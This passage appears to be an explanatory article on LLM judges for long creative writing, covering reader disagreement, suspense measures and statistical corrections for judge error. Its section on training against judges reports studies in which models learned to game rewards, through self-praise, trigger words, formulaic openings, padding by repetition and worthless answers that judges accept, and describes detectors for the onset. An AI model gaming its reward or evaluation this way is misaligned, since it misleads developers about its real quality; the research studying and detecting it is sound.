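The judge's stated confidence was misleading. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted, yet the errors were almost the same size (0.53 and 0.54). Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors, so a developer who sent the least confident predictions to human experts would do no better than one who chose predictions at random.

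Lail also tested the method on the human labels in ChaosNLI. Each item started with 0 to 10 labels, and a tenth of the items could get more. Choosing the items with the highest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing those with the highest total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the items with the fewest labels, which doesn't require the method, removed almost as much error as the first approach, at 14.3 units.

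The simple count did so well because the regression valued nearly every prediction at about five labels, so items differed mainly in how many labels had already been collected. The method might do better if the judge were more familiar with some items than others, as it could be with popular genres over obscure ones. According to Lail, no public dataset has both that variation and enough labels per item to test this.

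When readers give numerical scores, some of their disagreement may arise because each reader is inconsistent. The same person might give a story 3 today and 4 next week. If each reader scores each text only once, researchers can't separate this inconsistency from real differences in taste. Rajendhran and colleagues hired two annotators who each scored each text once, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement was due to taste.

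### Suspense and unreliable narrators

A judge given a finished story sees the ending before it gives a score. To assess suspense, it would have to work out what a first-time reader doesn't yet know at each point. Llama 3.3's scores for surprise were almost unrelated to readers' scores.

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure a story's tension by how hard its ending is to predict, instead of asking a judge how tense the story is. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the story up to a certain sentence and predicts the ending 100 times. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with the actual continuation. They repeat this sentence by sentence, starting a tenth of the way into the story. The more predictions fail, the more tension the story is supposed to have. For example, 91% of the way through John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", 45 of the 100 predictions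 were wrong.

An earlier paper, *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (2020), took a related approach, treating suspense as a reduction in uncertainty about how the story will continue. Its model matched readers' sentence-by-sentence judgments of suspense with near-human accuracy.

Sui and colleagues compared their measure with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which Claude Sonnet 4 scores short stories on 22 criteria. They used *New Yorker* stories, two collections of amateur stories, and stories by the ten highest-ranked language models on EQ-Bench.

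| Stories | EQ-Bench score | Failed predictions, whole story | Failed predictions, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 78.6 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 60.9 | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 45.8 | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Top ten language models | 81.9 | 63.0% | 21.5% |

EQ-Bench ranks the language models first, while the new measure ranks them last, behind the amateurs. Their lead over the *New Yorker* on EQ-Bench is small enough to be due to chance, since the magazine's score has a margin of error of about four points. GPT-5.2 had a clearer lead, scoring 84.3 for stories of similar length.

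In a second experiment, three models each wrote stories for the same 32 prompts, once directly and once from a detailed plan that specified what to withhold from the reader and when to reveal it. Predictions about the last fifth of the story failed more often with the plan for all three models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories, the failure rate rose from 13.7% to 34.0%. None of the EQ-Bench scores changed significantly. This is better evidence that an ordinary rubric can miss changes in predictability, because differences between magazine fiction and chatbot stories can't explain the result.

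The measure may not capture what readers feel. Language models may predict one another's stories easily because they plot in similar ways, and a human reader might not see the same endings coming. Sui and colleagues used Qwen only for the measurement, but that doesn't rule out this problem if models from different developers plot alike.

Another problem is that the judge sees at most the next 2,000 words of the actual story, so early in a longer story it compares predicted endings with events in the middle. This could inflate the failure rate for *New Yorker* stories, which run up to 5,000 words, while the language models' stories had a median length of about 1,100. Sui and colleagues report that length doesn't explain the ranking. The figures for the last fifth of each story avoid the problem, because a fifth of 5,000 words is only 1,000.

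As a direct check, five humanities scholars rated the tension of six machine-written stories. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the failure rates, but with only six stories the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.50 to 1. The two stories with the highest failure rates, 86.5% and 85.8%, got average ratings of 2.6 and 4.8 out of 5. The measure and the readers disagreed on four pairs of stories. In one of those pairs, the failure rates differed by 24 percentage points, more than the 13.5 points between the *New Yorker* and the language models, although Sui and colleagues say the disagreements were only about stories with similar failure rates.

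The comparison of endings is also noisy. Two human annotators agreed on 70.5% of predicted endings, and the judge agreed with individual annotators on 62.9%. For predictions made late in a story, the annotators agreed with each other more than usual (kappa 0.495), but the judge matched their shared verdicts less well (0.271). The large gap between the *New Yorker* and the language models in the last fifth was therefore measured where the judge is weak. Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which let the judge accept an ending that was right in its general direction but required the annotators to find the specific event in the story.

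A story can also be unpredictable without being tense. A story with a random ending would get a high score, so Sui and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside others. They regard unpredictability as necessary for tension, but this is debatable. The prologue of *Romeo and Juliet* announces that the lovers will die, and audiences still find the play tense.

To judge a story with an unreliable narrator, a model has to recognise that what the narrator says may not be what happened. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with mathematics teachers. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what the teachers and their interviewer meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and trained evaluators rated 60 of them. The judge's scores followed the evaluators' general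 ranking of the models. But its scores for the correctness and faithfulness of individual interpretations often differed from the evaluators' ratings, especially when the meaning was subtle or not literal. A narrator who lies for 200 pages is probably harder to interpret than a teacher who speaks indirectly, though the study didn't test that.

### Several uncertainties in one book

A long story can make all these demands at once. Suppose a retired doctor narrates a novel. In chapter 2 she says she may be confusing two patients, and in chapter 19 the reader learns that she has always known which one she let die. Some readers find the revelation devastating and others feel cheated.

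A judge biased against hedging may mark down chapter 2, and if it scores one chapter at a time, it can't see that the doubt prepares for chapter 19. It may then treat the revelation as a mistake. A rule like Wan and Chen's, which caps the consistency score of any chapter with an explicit contradiction, could lower the score for a lie that the author planned. Judging from a summary may not help either. If the summary states as fact that the doctor confused two patients, when she only claimed it, the later chapter looks like an error.

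Even a judge that follows the plot has to deal with divided readers. If half of them give a novel 5 and half give it 1, the average is 3, the same as for a novel that everyone finds mediocre. A training reward is usually a single number, so it can't show this difference. The judge may also be very confident in its score, which gives the developer no reason to ask more readers.

There is little direct evidence on how judges cope with this combination. None of the experiments described here used a story longer than 5,000 words. Sui and colleagues make no claims about longer fiction, because they expect nearly every prediction of a novel's ending to fail when the model has read only the opening chapters. They suggest that a chapter-by-chapter version of the measure might solve this, but they haven't built one.

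A dataset that showed how readers disagree about whole novels would also be expensive. Paying 100 people to read each of the 150 novels that Yang and Jin used to test their judges would cost about $1.7 million, at the reading speed and pay assumed earlier.

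## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge?

A bias that barely affects an evaluation can change a policy a great deal, because training keeps reinforcing the texts that the judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

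A judge's bias depends on features of the text, such as ornate prose, so a policy can learn to produce those features more often. It can't learn to exploit noise in the judge's scores, because the noise changes from one judgment to the next.

### How selection favours bias

Suppose 10% of a policy's stories have a feature that adds 0.3 points to the judge's score without improving the story. Quality and noise together have a standard deviation of 1 point. In a one-off evaluation, the feature raises the policy's average score by 0.03 points, which hardly matters.

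If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring quarter of the stories, about 34% of the stories with the feature are kept, compared with 24% of the others, so the feature's share rises from 10% to almost 14%. If the policy learns to write like the selected stories and the developer repeats the selection, the share reaches about 40% after five rounds and over 80% after ten. By that point the feature inflates the average score by 0.25 points, up from 0.03 at the start. GRPO adjusts probabilities instead of discarding stories, but it favours the feature for the same reason.

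This feature can add at most 0.3 points, because a story either has it or doesn't. Ornament and padding have no such limit, because a policy can always add more.

The problem gets worse when the stories differ less in quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and bias and noise each have a standard deviation of 0.5, all independent and normally distributed. The highest-scoring of eight stories is then expected to beat the average story by 1.16 points in quality and 0.29 in bias. If training reduces the standard deviation of quality to 0.2, the lead in quality falls to 0.08 and the lead in bias rises to 0.48, so the same judge now selects more for bias than for quality.

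Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, known as over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human readers and trained other reward models to imitate it, using its labels. As they optimised against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, while the original model's score rose at first and then fell. The original model's scores were higher when the imitation was larger and trained on more labels.

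### A judge with a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody can observe true quality, and a judge's biases are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by adding a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, which gave a "clean" score. A second judge checked for one of four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. The reward was 0.5 higher if the answer had that feature.

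The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on two tasks: following instructions and answering health questions. Each of the eight runs gave a bonus for one feature, and in six of them the model learned to exploit it. The exceptions were the runs that rewarded blessings in the instruction task and the format in the health task. The researchers suspect these features were too rare for the model to discover in time.

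The researchers dated the start of the exploitation to the first step at which two measures both exceeded their thresholds. These were the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. After that step, the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
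|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in successful answers. Within each task, runs with higher ratios had earlier onsets, probably because training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers. With only three runs per task, this pattern would occur by chance one time in 36. If the explanation is right, a judge's bias toward rich imagery should be easy to exploit in fiction, because good stories often have rich imagery.

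Once the policy had discovered a feature, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one that rewarded the format. Qwen3-4B produced that format in only 66% of trials even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread.

Exploiting a bonus also damaged the models' abilities. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training without a bonus raised this to 33.3, while the three models that exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the one trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and the three that exploited a bonus scored between 36.1 and 44.4. Self-praise did the most damage on both tests.

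The bonus was much larger than many natural biases. At 0.5, it was as large as the clean score an answer had to exceed to count as successful. The clean score also came from an LLM judge, so it had its own unknown biases. The experiment shows how reward and quality can diverge, but not how soon they would in training on stories.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. Its best version found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A single answer can look good, and the shortcut shows only when someone compares early answers with late ones.

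### Which weakness will a policy find first?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. Their judges decided whether answers to maths problems matched a reference. The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, including meaningless symbols and introductions to an explanation that never follows.

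Their prediction uses two measurements made before training: how often the policy produces a pattern, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying them gives the pattern's exposure, which they express as the number of undeserved rewards to expect in a training step of 256 answers. If the policy produces one pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is

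256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1

A second pattern that the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of only 1.2. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge wrongly accepts the second more often.

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 answers), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning examples, at three rates, before most of the runs. They then trained it with GRPO in 36 main runs against seven judges, and it exploited the judge in 12. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two.

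Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine were correct. In four of these runs, a rule blocked one pattern, like a fix a developer might add after discovering a loophole. Each time, the policy exploited a different pattern instead, so fixing one weakness can lead a policy to exploit another. The researchers had used exposure to identify the new pattern in advance in three of the four runs.

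Exposure also predicted when exploitation began, and doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before that point. But it predicted only the first exploit. Later in several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often overtook the first one.

The policy exploited the judges only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47 (using the sample standard deviation). If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets only 0.54. An undeserved reward therefore has a much larger effect when honest attempts usually fail. A more accurate judge wasn't necessarily safer. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs. It exploited the model from which that judge was built, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one of three.

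These results don't transfer directly to fiction. A story judge gives a range of scores instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, and the researchers had to train most of the bad habits into the policy first. That step may be unnecessary in fiction. POLARIS-9B's starting model already wrote ornate prose, so training could reinforce the habit from the first step if the judge rewarded it.

### Failures in long writing

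Wu and colleagues describe three ways LongWriter-Zero exploited its rewards during training. It used formulaic openings, such as a scene set early in the morning, because the writing reward model reliably scored them well. It inserted sophisticated-sounding words that made a text seem more expert without adding anything. It also reached target lengths by repeating passages with slight changes, which penalties for overlapping sentences and word sequences didn't always detect.

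To reduce the repetition, they added checks on the text's structure and several stages of detection for repeated wording and patterns. They report that these measures substantially reduced the most common exploits without eliminating them, but give no counts. For the other two exploits, they mainly propose future work, such as regular human checks and reward models that give more weight to facts and to how a text develops.

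Rajendhran and colleagues measured repetition in POLARIS by counting repeated four-word sequences and duplicate lines. If 30% of a story's four-word sequences are repeats, 10% repeat within a short window, and 10% of the lines are duplicates, the software cuts a reward of 0.50 to about 0.10. These counts can miss reworded paragraphs, so the rubric also lets the judge deduct points when a story keeps restating the same content in different words.

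Training did less to correct ornate prose, even though the POLARIS rubric deducts points for it. In GPT-5.4's ratings, POLARIS-9B improved on the starting model by only 1.0 point out of 20 for purple prose and 1.1 for forced poetry and metaphor, compared with 6.3 for weak dialogue. The researchers suggest that the starting model's ornate style is hard to change in a short training run. They didn't compare runs with and without the deduction, so the deduction may have kept the prose from getting worse.

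Short stories also earned inflated scores, because they gave the judge fewer sentences to criticise. Rajendhran and colleagues corrected for this only mildly, because a dominant length penalty often made training unstable.

### LongWriter-Zero's conflicting results

LongWriter-Zero led the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used. When Rajendhran and colleagues ranked stories for 45 prompts, it came last of 17, behind the human writers and 15 other models. It came 15th of 16 on EQ-Bench Creative.

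The two teams mostly compared the model with different rivals, so it could lead in 2025 and come last in 2026 without the results contradicting each other. The only other model in both rankings is LongWriter-8B, which Bai and colleagues had trained by fine-tuning, so it offers the fairest comparison.

| Test | Team | LongWriter-Zero | LongWriter-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Write (Elo) | LongWriter-Zero | 1447 | 457 |
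| WritingBench, literature and art | LongWriter-Zero | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| LongBench-Write | LongWriter-Zero | 86.3 | 79.8 |
| WritingBench, literature and art (English only) | POLARIS | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| LongBench-Write | POLARIS | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| EQ-Bench Creative (Elo) | POLARIS | 1011 | 800 |
| 45 story prompts (Elo) | POLARIS | 800 | 871 |

Some of the conflict comes from how strict the judges are. On WritingBench, both models scored 3.8 points lower with the POLARIS team's judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, than with the small trained judge that Wu and colleagues used. LongWriter-Zero led by 0.7 points with both judges.

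A stricter judge can't explain all of the difference in LongBench-Write scores, however. Part of the score is for length, and software computes that part from word counts. LongWriter-Zero scored 84.2 for length in its own team's test and 73.0 in the POLARIS team's, so the texts must have differed. The teams may have generated them with different prompts or settings.

The order of the two models reversed only on the 45 story prompts, which came from a set requesting 1,000 to 12,000 words. Across that set, LongWriter-Zero wrote about 10,000 words almost regardless of the length requested. When a prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words, its median story was 10,990 words long. On average, 58% of the non-empty lines in its stories were exact copies of earlier lines. It repeated itself far less on WritingBench and LongBench-Write, where its texts averaged 2,500 to 3,400 words.

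The heavy repetition is consistent with reward hacking but doesn't prove it. In training, Wu and colleagues cut texts off at 14,000 tokens, or about 10,500 words including the plan. LongWriter-Zero's stories in this test averaged 11,500 words, which means many were longer than anything it could have finished in training, and no reward had discouraged repetition past the cutoff. Rajendhran and colleagues saw the same pattern with different sampling settings and attribute it to the trained model. They didn't test the model from before reinforcement learning, which would have shown whether training caused the repetition.

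The criteria also differed. The Arena-Write judge's instructions allowed justified repetition. The ranking on the story prompts counted how closely each story matched the requested length, which penalised LongWriter-Zero for writing four times too much. In a separate test with the POLARIS rubric, LongWriter-Zero lost 36.8 points for padding, over-explanation and generic language, compared with 9.2 for POLARIS-9B.

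Both teams had an interest in the outcome. Wu and colleagues created Arena-Write and used as its judge the same model they had built their writing reward from. Rajendhran and colleagues wrote the POLARIS rubric and used Gemini 3 Flash both to train their model and to rank the stories. Each team's model did well in that team's tests. Using Flash in training may have improved POLARIS-9B's ranking, but it doesn't obviously explain why Flash ranked LongWriter-8B above LongWriter-Zero. Software counted the duplicate lines, so that count doesn't depend on any judge.

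Human readers haven't settled the question. Wu and colleagues' annotators preferred LongWriter-Zero to two strong models on general writing requests, but the POLARIS annotators read nothing by LongWriter-Zero. There is good evidence that LongWriter-Zero handles length badly and repeats itself when prompted for stories, but this doesn't overturn its earlier results on other kinds of writing. Rajendhran and colleagues say their analysis doesn't apply to the benchmarks LongWriter-Zero was intended for.

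### What a second judge can catch

If a developer evaluates a policy with the same judge that trained it, any gain from exploiting the judge's weaknesses looks like progress. Suppose training raises the judge's score by 20 points, of which 8 reflect better writing, 7 come from a quirk of that judge, and 5 come from a bias that many LLM judges share. A second judge with the shared bias but not the quirk would show a gain of 13 points, which is still 5 points too high.

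This is why Rajendhran and colleagues trained with Gemini 3 Flash and used GPT-5.4 for most of the scoring. They also had Claude Sonnet 5, from a third company, repeat Flash's comparisons for five of the models on EQ-Bench Creative. It ranked the models in almost the same order, reversing only two, which Flash had rated three points apart. POLARIS-9B's second place among the five therefore doesn't depend on Flash's particular preferences. All three companies' judges could still overrate the same kind of prose, a risk that Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge.

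A judge from another company also gives no protection if the policy has learned something that raises its scores from both judges. The self-praising model in the experiment by Wang and colleagues may be an example. Its instruction-following score had fallen from 31.7 to 23.7, the worst result in its group. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which an LLM judge compares answers, it scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that what the exploiting models had learned also raised their Arena-Hard scores. The differences are small, but a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen the self-praising model.

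## How can a judge's scores be checked and corrected?

A developer who can't afford to have people read every story can have them score a few hundred that the judge has also scored. Comparing the scores shows how often the judge errs in each direction, and those error rates can be used to correct its overall result for thousands of stories that nobody has read. This works only if the judge is fairly accurate and errs at the same rates on new stories as on the sample. Training a model to get high scores from the judge is likely to change those rates.

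### Correcting a judge's totals

Suppose a judge labels each story good or bad. A story counts as good if the human readers decided it was, perhaps by majority vote. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good stories it labels good, and its specificity is the share of bad stories it labels bad. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 labels nine in ten good stories good, but also four in ten bad ones.

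If 60 of 100 stories are good, this judge calls 54 of them good, along with 16 of the 40 bad ones, so it reports 70%. The correction works backwards from the 70%:

corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The formula also works for comparisons, where the share is one model's win rate.

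Raw scores can understate real differences between models as well as inflate results. If 40% of one model's stories are good and 80% of another's are, this judge reports 60% and 80%, which halves the gap.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors. If the judge's share is off by 2 points because the developer tested too few stories, the corrected share is off by 4 points when J is 0.5 and by 10 points when J is 0.2.

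The formula corrects totals, not individual verdicts. In the example, 16 of the 70 stories the judge calls good are bad, but nothing shows which 16. A developer can therefore use the formula to correct a benchmark result, but not the reward for a single rollout.

A judge that gives several grades needs a larger correction, based on how often it gives each grade to texts that people put in each grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the extremes of a six-grade scale. It graded about 312 of 1,000 items "weak accept" when 250 belonged there, and a correction based on 200 labelled items reduced this to about 265. Six grades require estimating 36 rates, so rare grades need a lot of labels.

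### When human labels alone are more precise

The developer could also use the human labels without the judge. If readers label 200 random stories from the example, the share they call good has a 95% margin of error of about 6.8 points. If the developer instead uses those 200 labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the corrected share has a wider margin, about 10.7 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other stories.

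Lee and colleagues calculate that if half the texts are good and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 for the judge to help. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and human labels alone were more precise than any judge's corrected verdicts. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

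Judges of creative writing are probably far from this threshold. The best judge that Chen and colleagues tested on WritingPreferenceBench agreed with readers on 64% of pairs. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.64, J would be 0.28. The corrected win rate between two evenly matched models would then need about 12 times as many human labels as a plain human sample to be equally precise.

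Lee and colleagues tested this correction on Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes to correct the win rates that GPT-4.1-mini gave six models, and repeated the test with 100 random splits. The average bias fell close to zero, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate two models of similar quality.

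Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also tests a method called PPI++ that relies on the judge only as far as it has earned it:

estimate = readers' share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in all stories − judge's share in the sample)

If the judge rates the whole collection higher than the sample, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate rises. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the readers'. For a useless judge, λ is zero and the human result is unchanged. In the example with 200 labels, λ would be 0.57 and the margin of error would be 5.7 points, slightly smaller than with the readers alone. The judge with 64% agreement would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 8%.

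PPI++ generally needs labels for texts by the model under test, while the older formula can reuse labels from another model. Suppose only 30% of an earlier model's stories were good, but the judge called 55% good, an overestimate of 25 points. Subtracting 25 points from the judge's 70% for the new model would give 45%, which is far too low. The older formula still gives 60%, because it uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on the share of stories that are good, though they can depend on which model wrote the stories.

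### One calibration for two models

Fiedler tested what happens when a developer applies labels for an existing model to a challenger. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions, so an answer key gave their true accuracy. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the right answer. The table gives the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge.

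| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Formula with Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Formula with each model's own labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

(The leads are medians over resampled data, so they can differ slightly from the gap between the columns.)

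Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The shared calibration assumes that Mistral Large accepts nearly all correct answers, so each rejection of a correct Gemma 3 answer counts as evidence that Gemma 3 was wrong. Some of these rejections may have been fair, since a model can choose the right answer after poor reasoning.

The raw verdicts ranked the two models in the wrong order. With a shared calibration, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so the correction can't fix the order. Here it turned a false deficit of 12.7 points into one of 33, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using each model's own labels removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the order right but overstated the lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same mistake as Mistral Large, with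 a raw difference of −11.5 points and a shared-calibration difference of −21.8.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This check flagged a clear problem in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. It flagged none in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6, when it was really ahead by 0.3.

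### Why training breaks the calibration

A writing model trained on a judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Its bad stories then have more of the features that led the judge to mistake other bad stories for good ones, so the judge's specificity falls.

Suppose 60% of a model's stories are good both before and after training, but the judge's specificity falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The judge now passes 28 of the 40 bad stories in every 100 instead of 16, so the share of all stories it passes rises from 70% to 82%. With the old calibration, the corrected share is (0.82 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or 84%. The correction therefore doubles the false gain from 12 points to 24.

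Training may also change the length and style of the stories, and Lee and colleagues warn that either can change a judge's errors. Fiedler's experiment is only indirect evidence, since it used multiple-choice questions and models that had not been trained against the judges. If anything, a policy trained to maximize the judge's scores should be a harder case than two unrelated models. The developer therefore needs new human labels for the trained model's stories, even if many already exist for the old model's.

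### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a correction that comes with a guarantee and requires no human labels. The developer changes something about a text that shouldn't affect its score, such as its formatting, and measures how much the judge's scores typically move. The method then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. This guarantees that such a change has at most a small, chosen probability of moving the final scores by more than a chosen tolerance.

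The scores must shrink until

shrinkage factor × typical movement × √(2 / probability) < tolerance

Suppose the scores typically move by 0.2 points, and the developer wants at most a 1% chance of a movement above 0.5. The square root is 14.1, so the shrinking factor has to be below 0.18. Two stories that scored 4 and 8 then end up less than 0.71 points apart. The developer can make the noise as small as they like, so the limit on movement comes mostly from shrinking the scores.

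Feuer and colleagues applied the method to four older judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 chatbot questions. The adjusted rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.61 to 0.99. The tolerance is 0.5 in the paper's summary of results but 0.05 in its experimental settings, so it isn't clear how strict the guarantee was.

A high correlation with the original ranking doesn't show that either ranking is right. If a judge scores an ornate story higher than a better plain one, shrinking both scores keeps them in that order. The researchers make no claim about accuracy. Their guarantee covers an unmeasured bias only if its effect is no larger than that of the biases they measured. Reformatting a story is easy, but nobody can make its prose more ornate and be sure that its quality stays the same.

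The method would also help little with training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would undo the shrinking and magnify the added noise.

### Modelling readers and judges together

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines human and LLM verdicts in one statistical model. For each pair of texts, A and B, it estimates the probabilities that A is better, that B is better, and that they tie. It also estimates how often each human rater confuses these three outcomes, and how strongly each LLM judge favours the text it reads first.

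The model needs verdicts in both orders to separate the effect of order from the quality of the stories. Suppose that, leaving ties aside, a judge chooses story A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, are about 2 and 0. The model assumes that reading A first adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and reading it second subtracts the same amount. Averaging the two therefore cancels the order effect and gives about 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that A wins. With verdicts from only the first order, the developer couldn't tell how much of the 88% was due to A's position. In practice a judge returns a single verdict each time, so the model has to estimate the order effect from many pairs.

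Human raters also need the option to call a tie. When Zhang and colleagues removed it in a simulation, the model underestimated the probability of a tie by about 10 points, even after 1,000 comparisons.

They also tested the model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. To see whose views the combined verdict reflected, they hid one rater's labels at a time and predicted them.

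| Evidence used | Experts' labels predicted | Crowdworkers' labels predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Other raters only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| LLM judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the LLM judge moved the verdict towards the experts and away from the crowdworkers. Statistics can't show which group was right. The statistical model assumes that each rater usually reports the true verdict, so a reader with unusual taste can look careless. Its uncertainty was a useful warning of divided opinion, since human disagreement was about twice as high in the fifth of pairs with the least certain verdicts as in the fifth with the most certain.

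The model accounts for only one bias of LLM judges, the order in which they see the texts. If a judge prefers ornate prose whether it comes first or second, the model counts this as evidence of quality, and only the human labels can offset it.

### A checking procedure for long creative text

None of these four papers tested long fiction. The procedure below is based on the errors that they and earlier studies describe, but it has not been tested as a whole. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a trained model writes better stories of up to 12,000 words than its starting model.

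1. Give readers a blind, random sample. They compare the two models' stories for the same prompts without knowing who wrote them or what the judge decided, and they can call a tie. This detects biases that all the LLM judges share and shows whether training has changed the judge's errors. If people see only the cases where the judge was uncertain, they will miss its confident mistakes. With 200 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. One reading of each pair would cost about $5,000 for 10,000-word stories, at the rates assumed earlier. Several readers should judge at least some of the same pairs, so that the developer can see how far they agree.

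2. Have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which detects position bias. A verdict that reverses counts as undecided, and the developer should report how many do.

3. Repeat the comparisons without changing anything, which detects random instability. This also helps to interpret the previous step. If 30% of verdicts change on repetition and 32% change when the order is swapped, order matters little. If the figures are 2% and 40%, it matters a great deal. Ruling out a lucky training run still takes a second run with a different random seed.

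4. Use judges from several model families, including some unrelated to the training judge and to either writing model. This detects self-preference and tricks that work on only one judge. Agreement between judges is only weak evidence that a gain is real, as Fiedler's two judges showed by making the same mistake.

5. Report results by length, with human labels for each range. This detects errors that grow or shrink as texts get longer. Suppose 60% of both short and long stories are good, and the judge's sensitivity is always 0.9, but its specificity is 0.8 for short stories and 0.4 for long ones. It calls 62% of the short stories and 78% of the long ones good. Correcting both with the average specificity of 0.6 gives 44% and 76%, a gap of 32 points between groups of equal quality. The developer should also report the number of words written next to the number requested, so that a model can't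 gain by writing less.

6. Read passages in full, and some stories from beginning to end. This detects weak prose and repetition that a summary hides. The passages should come from random places, because a model may write a good opening and then start to repeat itself. Complete readings are still needed to find contradictions between distant passages and to judge whether the ending follows from what came before.

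When the blind readers and the LLM judges disagree about which model is better, more LLM verdicts won't settle the question. The developer can pay for more human readings, or report the human result with its margin of error and make a weaker claim.
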